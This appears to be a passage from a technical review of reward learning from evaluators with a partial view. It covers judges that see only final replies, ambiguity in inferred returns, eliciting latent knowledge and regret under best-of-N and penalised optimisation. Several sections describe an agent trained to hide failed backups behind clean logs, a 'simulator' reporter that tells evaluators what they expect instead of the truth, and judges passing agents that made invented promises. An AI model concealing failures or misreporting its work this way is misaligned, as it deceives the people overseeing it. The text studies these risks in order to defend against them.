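The human study in *RLHS* is closer to the ideal because the same people gave a rating before and after they learned the truth. Participants asked a chatbot about products in an imaginary shop, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then found out whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. One chatbot had learned from feedback given before the outcome was known, and the other from feedback given after a simulated outcome:

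| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (standard deviation) | Rating after outcome (standard deviation) | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 (0.94) | 2.65 (1.55) | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 (1.05) | 3.71 (1.10) | 23% |

In the first ratings, the chatbot that misled people got a slightly higher average, and its ratings were slightly less spread out. Disagreement rose only once people knew more, presumably because some had been lucky with their purchases and others had not. However, the standard deviations cover ten different shopping scenarios, so they don't measure disagreement about a single conversation.

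In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) controlled what information participants had. People compared short drives in a video game in which every move lost a point, coins earned a point and reaching the goal earned 50. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could show some participants a figure that is normally hidden, either the points earned during the drive or how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones. These figures can favour different drives, since a car may collect coins while heading away from the goal. Participants' choices closely followed whichever figure they saw. The experiment measured how well people conformed to a formula rather than how much they agreed with each other, but it suggests that a developer could create agreement around either answer by choosing which figure to display.

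### Judges that see only the outcome

Recent experiments with AI agents control more precisely what the evaluator sees, but their judges are language models rather than people. Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk in *trajectory-judge* and started from runs in which the agent did everything correctly. A program then introduced one fault into a copy of a run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

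A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these four types of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it read was identical. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they could see, so Mohammadi tested every combination and found that both mattered. A judge that saw only the reply couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones, even when told to check each step. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than correct ones. When it was told to check each step, the gap was 100 points.

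The first result applies to people too. If a faulty run and a correct run look identical to evaluators, they must give each label with the same probability to both, so disagreement can't be higher on average for the faulty run. At best, disagreement can identify a kind of log that leaves evaluators unsure, but not which of those logs come from failed runs.

Giving the judge all the information didn't always help either. One type of fault added an invented promise to the reply, for example that the agent had cancelled a subscription no step had mentioned. Mohammadi took three verdicts from the judge that checked every step and used the majority verdict. This missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, including 32 that all three verdicts missed.

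Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found the same combination of consistency and error in 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. The agents could change customer records, and a benchmark checked the final state of the database. A model judge that read the conversation and the log of the agent's actions gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed the benchmark, the judge passed 929.

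Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record when it should have refused. The judge passed all 11. Adding the company's policy made no difference, and giving the judge the full transcript led it to catch only one. The strongest judge still passed 6. With the policy it caught all 11, but it then rejected most of the conversations that people had judged correct. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, since most of these judges had what they needed and didn't use it.

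The two people had the policy, the transcript and the database changes, yet they disagreed on at least one of three questions for 62 of the 120 conversations. That rate isn't typical, because Im deliberately included many difficult cases. The judge's 98.2% agreement with itself isn't comparable with agreement between two people, because a model that judges a conversation twice is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Still, ranking these evaluators by consistency would have put the judge above the people who caught its mistakes.

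Disagreement was a more useful warning in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026). Four model judges and human clinicians assessed whether AI responses were appropriate. When approval by two of the four judges was enough, the panel accepted 16 responses that the stricter clinician had rejected. Requiring all four to approve roughly halved that number, so the judges had disagreed on about half of those 16 responses and unanimously approved the rest. This was an exploratory analysis of only 50 responses, and the best single judge did about as well as the unanimity rule.

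Evaluators also disagree for reasons other than missing information. Given the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref, a developer who investigated every divided pair would spend much of their time on differences over length, format and taste.

### Does imperfect feedback always leave an error floor?

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) makes the much broader claim that whenever human feedback doesn't fully convey the target, any model that learns mainly from it will keep making some errors, however much data it has. If that is true, developers could assume a positive error floor without measuring anything.

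The main theorem assumes that all information about the target comes from human feedback, that training finds the predictor that best fits this feedback, and that every such predictor is worse than the best possible one by at least some positive amount. It concludes that the trained model will be worse by at least that amount. The proof is valid, but the theorem assumes the minimum gap it is supposed to establish, and doesn't show that incomplete feedback always produces one.

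Disagreement often doesn't rise where evaluators lack information. Suppose evaluators know the right answer to every question, but a faulty button reverses 20% of their labels at random. The feedback is insufficient by Rodriguez Dominguez's definition, because no single label fully reveals the truth. But the majority is still right on every question, so with enough data the error against the target falls to zero. The Bayes error for predicting the labels stays at 20%.

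When human bias favours the best policy, people still like that policy best. For example, if policy A is worth 1 and policy B is worth 0, and people overrate A by 0.5, they still choose A. This contradicts a separate theorem about RLHF, according to which the policy people like best must be worse than the truly best one whenever human bias favours some policies more than others.

Another of the paper's theorems is essentially sound. If two different truths produce exactly the same labels, no learner can use those labels to tell them apart, so some errors are unavoidable wherever both are possible. The backup logs have this problem, which depends on what evaluators can't see rather than on feedback being imperfect in general.

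The experiments don't support the broader claim. In the main test on real preference data, reward models trained only on human labels were 39.9% to 44.1% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all their predictions would have made them more accurate, which suggests a fault in the set-up rather than a limit on human feedback. In a test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% when the score came entirely from a signal indicating whether each answer was correct. This was bound to happen because the test also measured whether answers were correct.

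### Relabelling a sample with full information

To measure the effect of missing information, a developer can take a random sample of the preference pairs, show evaluators everything relevant, such as the backup file or the sources an answer cites, and ask them to choose again. The share of choices that reverse estimates how often missing information changes the label. If 40 of 400 choices reverse, the rate is 10%, plus or minus 3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

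Some people would have changed their minds anyway, so the developer also needs a control group that chooses again without new information. If 6% of choices reverse in a control group of 400, the new information accounts for only about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. Measuring a small effect therefore requires a larger sample.

The same sample can show whether disagreement is a useful warning in this dataset. Suppose evaluators were originally unanimous on 300 of the 400 pairs and divided on the other 100. If 36 of the 40 reversals are among the divided pairs, the reversal rate is 36% there and about 1% elsewhere, so checking the divided pairs would find most of the reversals. If only 10 are, the rate is 10% in both groups, and disagreement doesn't help locate reversals. The control group matters here too, because people reverse their choices more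 often on close calls.

Relabelling works only if someone can obtain the full information. *RLHS* used an imaginary shop, where the outcome of a purchase was available within minutes, but the outcome of real career advice may not be known for years. A developer may also not know which information matters, and evaluators who receive more documents but not the important one will confirm their first choice.

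A random sample can also miss rare but serious problems. If one pair in 1,000 hides such a problem, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 pairs. The rate at which evaluators miss problems can also change after training. Wen and colleagues' evaluators became much worse at spotting mistakes after RLHF changed the model, so a sample taken beforehand would have underestimated how often they missed them.

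### Mixing cheap and costly labels

Fully informed labels are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on questions with known answers. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and that of an unreliable label at $0.10. They then trained a language model on the unreliable labels first and the correct ones afterwards, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

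| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A developer with very little money should buy only cheap labels, because they can't afford enough correct ones to train on. Cheap labels are a waste if the developer has plenty of money. On a budget between these, the developer should buy many cheap labels to teach the model roughly what the task is, and a smaller number of correct ones to improve it further.

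The cheap labels came from a small language model, not from people with a limited view. Its mistakes may be scattered enough that a larger model can learn the right answers despite them, particularly if the larger model could already partly do the task. Evaluators who read only logs make the same mistake every time a failure is hidden, and more of their labels would reinforce it. For preference data from such evaluators, correct labels are probably worth buying at smaller budgets than the table suggests.

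Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the questions where the model was least certain after training on the cheap labels. At $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and at $1,025 it made no difference. The method finds mistakes only where the model is uncertain. A reward model trained on clean backup logs would be confident about all of them, so the developer would not pay for the check that would reveal the empty file.

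## Can the evaluator be modelled well enough?

Researchers have recovered the target from evaluators with a partial view only in small simulated tasks, where the researchers programmed the evaluators' beliefs themselves. With real people, a developer has to estimate what evaluators believe about the part they can't see and how they turn beliefs and values into choices, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine either.

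In the three-outcome backup example, the evaluator picks a clean log over an error log 62% of the time, so a clean log must be worth 0.5 more. Suppose the developer also knows that a working backup is worth 1 and a reported failure 0. The inferred value of a hidden failure still depends on how often the evaluator thinks a clean log conceals one:

| Clean logs thought to hide a failure | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
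|---|---|
| 5% | −9 |
| 10% | −4 |
| 50% | 0 |

### Any behaviour fits any values

The broadest doubt comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a set of values and a decision rule that turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes built into the rule. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any set of values fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable rule. The proof is that the rule "do what this person does" ignores the values, so it produces the same behaviour whatever they are.

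Here are three explanations of the evaluator's 62%:

| Values | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| The clean log is better by 0.5 | Usually pick the better log (β = 1) |
| The clean log is worse by 0.5 | Usually pick the worse log (β = −1) |
| Both logs are equally good | Pick clean logs 62% of the time out of habit |

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit them. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with a more familiar ambiguity about rewards, which an observer can remove by watching someone who always acts optimally in enough different environments.

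Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of values and decision rule by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't pick out the true values. Adding a minus sign to both the values and the rule in the true pair gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour from the opposite values, and its program is hardly any longer. A few extra lines will also turn any pair into an empty explanation, in which the person values doing exactly what they do, so empty explanations are always among the simplest.

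The argument assumes a programming language that can express these conversions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, but they would need to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account most people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They give examples but no proof. Developers face a problem even without this conjecture, since a near-tie between the true values and their opposite is enough to cause it.

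Avoiding this result requires assumptions about people that their behaviour can't confirm. Assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer rules out the explanation with β = −1. Assuming the whole Bradley–Terry formula and a known belief matrix goes much further, and gives unique returns whenever the ambiguity theorem allows it. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong to assume that human error is purely random, because many mistakes are systematic. A developer could instead study how people choose in a task where their goal is known, such as a game with a fixed scoring system, and assume that they choose the same way elsewhere.

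It may also help to look at how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds four tens, which would beat her. She calls either way, but the calculation behind the call is different. An observer who could see that calculation would still need to know what each step stood for.

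The result rules out only reward learning methods that make no assumptions about how people choose, and RLHF has always made some. But the result also means that a good fit to the labels is no evidence for those assumptions. Xing's proof that choices can't separate value, attention and defaults raises the same difficulty for a much narrower family of decision rules.

### Small errors in the belief matrix

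If we accept the Bradley–Terry formula, there is some good news about beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the belief matrix doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose the true matrix leaves no ambiguity, and the developer uses a slightly wrong one and chooses the returns that best fit the evaluator's judgements. If the error in the beliefs is small enough, then:

error in returns ≤ error in beliefs × size of the true returns × Q

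Q depends only on the true belief matrix and on how returns add up across states. As the error in the beliefs shrinks to zero, so does the error in the returns. The same theorem limits how much value a policy trained on the inferred returns can lose.

This is little comfort when Q is huge, which happens when different observations lead to nearly the same beliefs. Suppose the backup agent produces two kinds of clean log. The evaluator thinks a short one hides a failure with probability 0.10 and a long one with probability 0.12. Let w be the value of a working backup and h that of a hidden failure, with an error log worth 0:

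short log: 0.90w + 0.10h  and  long log: 0.88w + 0.12h

If w is 1 and h is −4, the short log is worth 0.50 and the long log 0.40. Solving the equations the other way round gives:

h = short + 0.90 × (long − short) / 0.02

An error in the measured value of the long log is therefore multiplied by 0.90/0.02, or 45. If the developer measures 0.41 instead of 0.40, the inferred value of a hidden failure moves by 0.45, from −4 to −3.55. With β set to 1, reducing the standard error of the long log's value to even 0.01 takes about 42,000 comparisons between long logs and error logs.

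Errors in the beliefs do more damage. Suppose the developer measures both values perfectly but has the wrong probability for the long log:

| Probability the developer uses | Inferred value of a working backup | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.83 | −2.5 |
| 0.12 (correct) | 1 | −4 |
| 0.11 | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.09 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the developer is wrong by three percentage points and has mixed up which log the evaluator trusts more. An agent trained on those returns would hide its failures.

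The fast backups described earlier make the inference much less sensitive to error, because the evaluator thought half of their clean logs hid a failure. Combined with ordinary logs, where the evaluator thought 10% did, they multiply an error in the measured value by 2.25 rather than 45, and a belief error of one percentage point moves the inferred value by only about 0.1. The rank calculation gives zero ambiguity for both pairs of logs, so a developer who runs it should also calculate how strongly the matrix magnifies small errors.

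The theorem covers only errors in the beliefs. If people don't choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, the inferred returns can be wrong even with a perfect belief matrix. But if β is the same for every comparison and the developer merely has the wrong value for it, the error scales all the inferred returns by the same factor and the best policy stays the same.

### Features instead of whole episodes

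A realistic belief matrix would be far too large to write down, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about features instead. In their example, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece of code contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator doesn't notice it. Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the feedback is consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including a large positive one.

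Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator values plain valid code at 2 and the same kind of code with an obvious vulnerability at −5. The developer can infer that a vulnerability lowers the value by 7, and so value the piece the evaluator misjudged at −5 instead of 2.

For this to work, the evaluator has to notice some vulnerabilities, but not all of them. The developer must know which ones the evaluator noticed and have another way to detect the rest. The belief model is then complete, meaning it leaves no ambiguity.

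Background knowledge can make a model complete without extra feedback. In another example from Lang and Forré, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and has to press a button, while the evaluator watches from below and can't tell which row the hand is in. If any reward is possible, the developer can raise the reward for pressing in one wrong position, lower it for the mirror-image position, and still fit the feedback. Requiring mirror-image positions to have equal value removes this ambiguity.

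Nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator uses, but Lang and Forré prove that a developer may not need one. A belief model covers the true model if it can reproduce every combination of returns and judgements that the true model allows. Suppose the evaluator thinks only about "vulnerabilities", and the developer's model has separate features for vulnerabilities in login code and vulnerabilities elsewhere. The developer's model can match the evaluator by giving both features the same weight. If a covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the feedback give the correct returns.

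These two requirements trade off against each other. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the true one, but it also adds weights that the feedback must determine. With the split feature, the evaluator would have to notice vulnerabilities both in login code and elsewhere. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in these representations, so a weighted sum of their components might be able to express whatever the evaluator cares about. The procedure would have three steps:

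1. Represent each observation as the evaluator understands it.
2. Find weights on these representations that predict the evaluator's judgements.
3. Apply the same weights to a capable model's representations of complete episodes.

The first step is the most speculative. If evaluators lack only information, the developer can give the model the same log they see. If they also lack expertise, the model has to reproduce their misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest using an earlier, less capable version of the model, or adding an instruction to "think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". They acknowledge that the instruction might change what the model writes without changing its internal representations in the right way.

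The guarantee also has a gap, because choices reveal values only up to a constant. Unless the representations meet an extra condition, this constant can distort the returns of some complete episodes more than others.

Lang and Forré did not test any of this in their 2025 paper, and they call the proposal preliminary. Neither they nor Lang and colleagues measured what a real evaluator believes.

### Changing how people choose

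Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's choices to fit a formula. In the driving game described earlier, they compared two rules for judging a drive, one based on the points it earned and the other on how good the driver's decisions were. Participants learned the scoring system beforehand, so the researchers could calculate how well each rule predicted the participants' choices.

Displaying the figure that a rule uses worked, as described earlier, but a real project couldn't do this, because it would have to know the target already. The researchers therefore also tried teaching people a rule, teaching it in one game and testing it in another, and changing only the wording of the question. Each intervention had its own control group:

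| Intervention | People per group | Choices fitted the points rule better? | Choices fitted the decisions rule better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

The control group for the last intervention answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

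In another experiment with ten people per group, some roads led through tunnels that sent the car to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the car ended up as well as the points. It did not do so significantly, but it did significantly shift people towards choosing by the quality of the decisions. A developer who reworded a question in a real project would have no known target to check for such a side effect.

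The groups that received teaching or a new question were very small. The significance tests also compare individual choices. Each person made about 50, and choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

A better fit didn't always lead to a better reward model, either. People taught to count points did so, but reward functions learned from their choices produced near-optimal driving less often than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with the points rule.

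Without any intervention, people's choices fitted the decisions rule fairly well. In the experiment with two games, untrained people followed it more closely than trained people followed the points rule, which most RLHF research on tasks with many steps assumes. The two rules rank complete drives identically if the drives start in the same place and nothing is random, so the difference comes from judging fragments. When a fragment ends before the car reaches its goal, people seem to consider what would probably happen next.

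### Beliefs about what the agent can do

What happens next depends on how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators' beliefs about this capability affect their choices. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. Another group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

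The researchers collected data from 259 people, kept 146 after attention and quality checks, and analysed 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the competent car did (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that across random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one more often than the reverse, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

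The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people were that confident in, as well as their preferences, so I would treat the size of the effect as a rough estimate.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should take an agent's weaknesses into account and judge an action by how the agent will behave after training, since a short route along a cliff is a bad choice for a clumsy driver. They tested this with simulated evaluators and an agent that moved around a grid with dangerous squares. Accurate beliefs about the agent helped in most settings, but not all. When the agent made half its moves at random, training with evaluators who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when evaluators assumed flawless play. But when only one move in ten was random, evaluators who assumed flawless play produced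 the better score, 3.1 compared with 1.5.

The human study suggests that the beliefs recorded in a belief matrix can change. It didn't measure probabilities, so it can't show how far a clean log's perceived reliability might shift. But one short video can change people's choices, and evaluators will see the agent succeed and fail as they work, so a developer shouldn't count on a difference as small as 0.10 against 0.12 staying the same throughout a labelling project.

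### Asking the AI what it knows

A developer might avoid modelling the evaluator's beliefs by getting the missing information from the AI. An agent that wrote an empty backup file may well represent that fact internally, even if the log doesn't show it. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues named the problem of extracting such information Eliciting Latent Knowledge. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved, but noted that a solution would bring training closer to the case where evaluators see everything.

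The difficulty is again one of identifiability. Suppose the developer trains a reporter, an extra part of the AI that answers the question "Did the backup work?" An honest reporter bases its answer on what the AI represents about the file. A simulator predicts what the evaluator would believe and gives that answer:

| Situation | Evaluator's belief | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
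| Error log | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Clean log, evaluator opens a good file | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Clean log, evaluator opens an empty file | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Clean log, nobody opens the empty file | Worked | Failed | Worked |

The two reporters differ only when nobody opens the empty file. If the developer leaves these cases out of the training data, both reporters fit the data perfectly. If evaluators label these cases from the log, the labels are wrong and training favours the simulator.

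Preferring the simpler reporter may not help. An honest reporter has to translate the AI's representation into human terms, while a simulator has to predict people's beliefs, and it isn't obvious which is easier to learn.

Better checks help up to a point. The developer could open a random sample of files after evaluators have recorded their beliefs, and train the reporter on the results. This would expose the simulator in the table, but not one that predicts what a person would believe after opening the file. That simulator would still give the wrong answer if the file looked normal but contained last month's data. Each improved check rules out one simulator but leaves another that predicts the result of the new check, and the remaining simulator is harmless only if the check covers everything that matters.

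Researchers can also examine the AI's internal representations. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which this sometimes showed whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. But researchers can only check a truth detector built this way on statements whose truth they can establish. For other statements, they face the same problem as the observer of Alice's poker game, who has to know what each step in her calculation stands for.

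The problem also affects the proposal to build belief models from AI representations. A capable model's representation of an episode may include whether the evaluator would approve of it. A reward model that relied entirely on this feature would fit all the feedback and still give a hidden failure a high score. More judgements from the same evaluators couldn't rule out this reward model, because the feature predicts those judgements too.

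## Does the remaining ambiguity change what a trained policy does?

Ambiguity matters only if return functions that fit the feedback equally well lead to different behaviour, and many don't. If two return functions both score a correct answer above a refusal, one by 2 points and the other by 3, an agent choosing between them should give the correct answer under both functions. The relevant quantity is regret, which is the value lost under the target return function by following a policy other than the best one.

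### Comparing the best policies

In the three-outcome backup example, comparisons between logs can't rule out any returns of this form:

working backup = 1 − t,  hidden failure = −4 + 9t,  visible failure = 0

The true returns have t = 0, but t could be any number. Suppose for simplicity that the agent can bring about any of the three outcomes. A working backup is best whenever t is below 0.5, so the ambiguity among these return functions causes no regret. A hidden failure is best when t is above 0.5. A developer who inferred the returns for t = 0.6 would assign 0.4 to a working backup, 1.4 to a hidden failure and 0 to the third outcome, and so would train the agent to write empty files and conceal them. The true return is 1 for a working backup and −4 for a hidden failure, so the regret is 5.

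The developer doesn't know the true returns, so they have to treat each feedback-compatible return function as possibly true. For every policy, they work out the loss under each return function and note the largest. If some policy's largest loss is zero, the ambiguity is harmless. Here are the losses if the developer knows that t lies between 0 and 0.6:

| Policy | Regret if t = 0 | Regret if t = 0.6 | Worst regret |
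|---|---|---|---|
| Working backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden failure | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Visible failure | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The gap in value between any two policies changes linearly with t, so checking the two ends of t's range is enough. If t is unbounded, every policy's worst regret is infinite. Lang and colleagues likewise warn that the ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret.

Regret also depends on what the agent can do. If the developer removed its ability to suppress warnings, hidden failures would be impossible, and a working backup would beat a visible failure for every t below 1. The feedback would be as ambiguous as before, but for t between 0 and 0.6 the ambiguity would no longer affect the policy.

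### Choosing for the worst case

A cautious developer could choose the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. If t is between 0 and 0.6, the lowest value is 0.4 for a working backup, −4 for a hidden failure and 0 for a visible failure. The developer would therefore choose a working backup, which is correct.

Without limits on t, the same rule would make the cautious agent fail and report the failure every night. A working backup is worth −999 if t is 1,000, and a hidden failure is worth −9,004 if t is −1,000, while a visible failure is always worth 0. This is a bad result because no return function compatible with the feedback ranks a visible failure first.

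Caution therefore works only if the developer knows something about the target that the feedback didn't provide, though a little can be enough. Suppose the developer knows that a hidden failure is never better than a reported one. Then t can't exceed 4/9, and a working backup is best under every remaining return function. Comparisons between logs can't establish that fact, but the developer could ask evaluators whether they would want to know about a failure.

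The rule also depends on which outcome the developer sets to zero, since choices reveal only differences in value. If the developer had set a working backup to 0 instead of a visible failure, the rule would have favoured the working backup even with no limits on t. Developers face the same problem when they take the lowest of several reward models' scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the lowest score is meaningless if each model has its own zero point, so they trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar correction, subtracting an average for each prompt before taking the minimum.

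Random policies cause another problem. An agent that makes a working backup nine nights in ten and hides a failure on the tenth has a value of 0.5 for every t, because evaluators who see a clean log imagine exactly this mix of outcomes. If the developer allowed such policies, the worst-case rule would rank this one above always making a working backup, even with t limited to between 0 and 0.6.

### How strongly the developer optimises

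When developers use reinforcement learning to optimise a policy against a reward model, they usually add a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting from the starting model. Under the ideal policy, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this formula to show that the damage from a mistaken score grows exponentially as the mistake gets larger or the penalty weaker.

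Suppose the backup agent starts with 80% working backups, 10% hidden failures and 10% visible failures, and the developer trains it on the false returns of 0.4, 1.4 and 0:

| Penalty λ | Working backup | Hidden failure | Clean logs | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 70% | 24% | 94% | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 47% | 97% | −1.36 |
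| 0.1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | almost 100% | −4.00 |

A strong penalty keeps the loss below 0.1, although the returns are badly wrong, but even the lightest training in the table makes the agent worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the change in true value equals the covariance between true value and e^(score/λ), divided by the average of e^(score/λ), both computed over the starting model's outputs. When λ is large, this is roughly the covariance between true value and score, divided by λ. Here the covariance between true value and score is −0.42. If it were positive, a little training would help despite the errors in the scores.

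A developer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling outputs from the starting model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest choosing between reward models this way, but the method needs trustworthy values for the sampled outputs, which for the backup agent would require someone to open the files.

### From reward-model error to regret

A reward model can be almost always right and still lead to high regret. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise gives equally good ones. The reward model scores the good answers correctly but scores the harmful one a point higher. It misranks only 0.2% of random pairs. But best-of-N sampling returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the N outputs, which happens 1% of the time when N is 10, 9.5% when N is 100 and 63% when N is 1,000.

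Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that regret depends on coverage as well as error. Coverage describes how well the starting model's outputs include those of the best policy. They measure it with a coefficient that is higher when coverage is worse. If the best policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100. For any selection method, there are cases in which regret is at least:

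¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error)

With a coefficient of 100 and a typical error of 0.1, this is 0.25, which is large if values run from 0 to 1.

Best-of-N sampling can do considerably worse. Raising N makes a good output more likely to appear, but the part of the regret bound that comes from scoring errors grows like √N. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

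Huang and colleagues avoid this decline by discarding outputs that score below a threshold and sampling from the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds it. This limits how much more likely any output can become. The method's regret is within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the same measure of distance from a trusted policy to reinforcement learning, penalising changes in how often the agent reaches each situation. It proves that this penalty improves the true reward, and the penalty gave better true performance in all its test environments.

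The bound on regret also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if very large errors are as rare as in a bell curve, the bound grows only like √(log N), where N is the number of outputs. Going from 10 outputs to 1,000 then multiplies the bound by 1.7, compared with 10 under √N growth. This guarantee isn't useful for the harmful answer above, because that answer's score has a large error while all the other scores are exact.

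Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that squared error is the wrong measure for reward models, which learn from comparisons. They use pairwise error, the share of pairs that the reward model orders differently from the target. But they also prove that pairwise error alone can't limit the loss in average value. Suppose a reward model gives the top tenth of outputs the same score. One in 1,000 of all outputs is in this group but worthless, and the others in the group are worth a million each. The pairwise error is about 0.1%. Because the scores in the group are identical, no selection method can use them to avoid the worthless outputs. In the worst case, it picks a worthless output at least 1% of the time and loses 10,000 on average. If values couldn't exceed 1, the average loss would be 0.01. The developer therefore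 again needs a limit on the target's values, which comparisons don't provide.

Sriraman and Block change the goal to win rate, the probability that a selected output beats a fresh one from the starting model. For this goal, they guarantee that best-of-N sampling is close to optimal when N is well chosen. To keep it from getting worse at large N, they propose picking at random from a top fraction of the outputs. If the developer draws 1,000 outputs and picks at random from the top 50, the harmful answer in the earlier example comes up about 2% of the time instead of 63%, and drawing more outputs doesn't raise this rate if the fraction stays the same. However, win rate counts all losing outputs equally, whether the fault is a lost database or a clumsy sentence.

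A developer who has only labels can easily overlook that these guarantees all measure error against the target. The ordinary reward model for the backup logs, which scores hidden failures as highly as working backups, predicts every choice probability exactly, so held-out labels give no sign of error. But the model's pairwise error against the target is 10% for the starting agent in the table, counting each false tie as half an error. With a top-tenth rule, the error term in Sriraman and Block's bound is then 1, the largest possible difference in win rate.

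### Training several reward models on the same labels

Developers can look for underdetermined scores by training several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They then optimise a policy against one of the models and check whether the others also give high scores to the policy's outputs. If models that fit the labels equally well score these outputs very differently, the labels didn't determine the scores.

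Eisenstein and colleagues ran an early large test of this kind. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models. On held-out summary comparisons, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made their rankings diverge further, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

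Averaging the scores of several reward models improved best-of-N sampling for summaries. Outputs chosen with a single reward model beat the starting model's outputs 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and using different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the outputs, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

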